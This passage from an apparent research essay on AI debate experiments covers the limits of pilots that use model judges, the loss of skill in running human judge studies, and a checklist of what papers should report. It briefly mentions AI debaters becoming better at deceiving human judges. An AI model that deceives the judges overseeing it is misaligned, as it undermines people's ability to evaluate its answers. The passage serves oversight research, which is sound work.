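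The two views concern different parts of the work. Models are good at finding faults in a text, but a team can't use them to find out whether people will find the task tedious. Michael and colleagues traced many wrong verdicts to judges who were inattentive, stopped too soon or misread the question. Better instructions, training or rules for stopping might prevent some of these errors, but a team would learn little about how common they will be from a pilot with model judges. Such a pilot could also make the team overconfident, since people and models can respond quite differently to the same debate.

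Cheap pilots have therefore probably made human studies easier to prepare but done little to preserve the skill of running them. Both 2026 debate teams had good reasons to choose designs that need little coaching, with a single session per person, but these designs add nothing to what is known about training judges over several months. The notes from the New York feedback sessions are still among the most detailed advice in print, but they date from when GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. Some of their tips for handling AI debaters, such as asking for a summary of the whole story, may no longer work.

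Researchers could find out how useful a pilot with model judges is by keeping a record. Before recruiting anyone, they would write down the problems the model judges revealed and the accuracy they expected from people. After testing with people, they would add the problems that only people revealed. A few such records would show which parts of a human pilot a team can safely skip.

### What a paper should record

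Most of the gaps described here would have cost little to fill at the time. A paper on debate or assisted judging, or its appendix, should include:

- **Instructions:** the exact text that judges and debaters read, including whether the honest debater may lie and how judges should treat unverified quotes.
- **Training:** what participants practised, what feedback they received, and when their sessions began to count.
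- **Abandoned rules:** each version the team tried, roughly how many sessions it ran, why it stopped, and one transcript that shows the problem.
- **Questions:** every question the team considered, with the filter that removed it.
- **Sessions:** the time of each turn, a code for each participant, and any change of player or rule.
- **Exclusions:** who was left out, for what reason, and whether the team decided on the rule before seeing the results.
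- **Transcripts and judgments:** the full exchange as the judge saw it, with the judge's confidence at each stage, released with the participants' consent.
- **Code and models:** a fixed copy of the software, the names of the model versions, and the prompts as the models received them, with every blank filled in.
- **People:** who recruited, trained and supervised the participants, so that a new team knows whom to ask.
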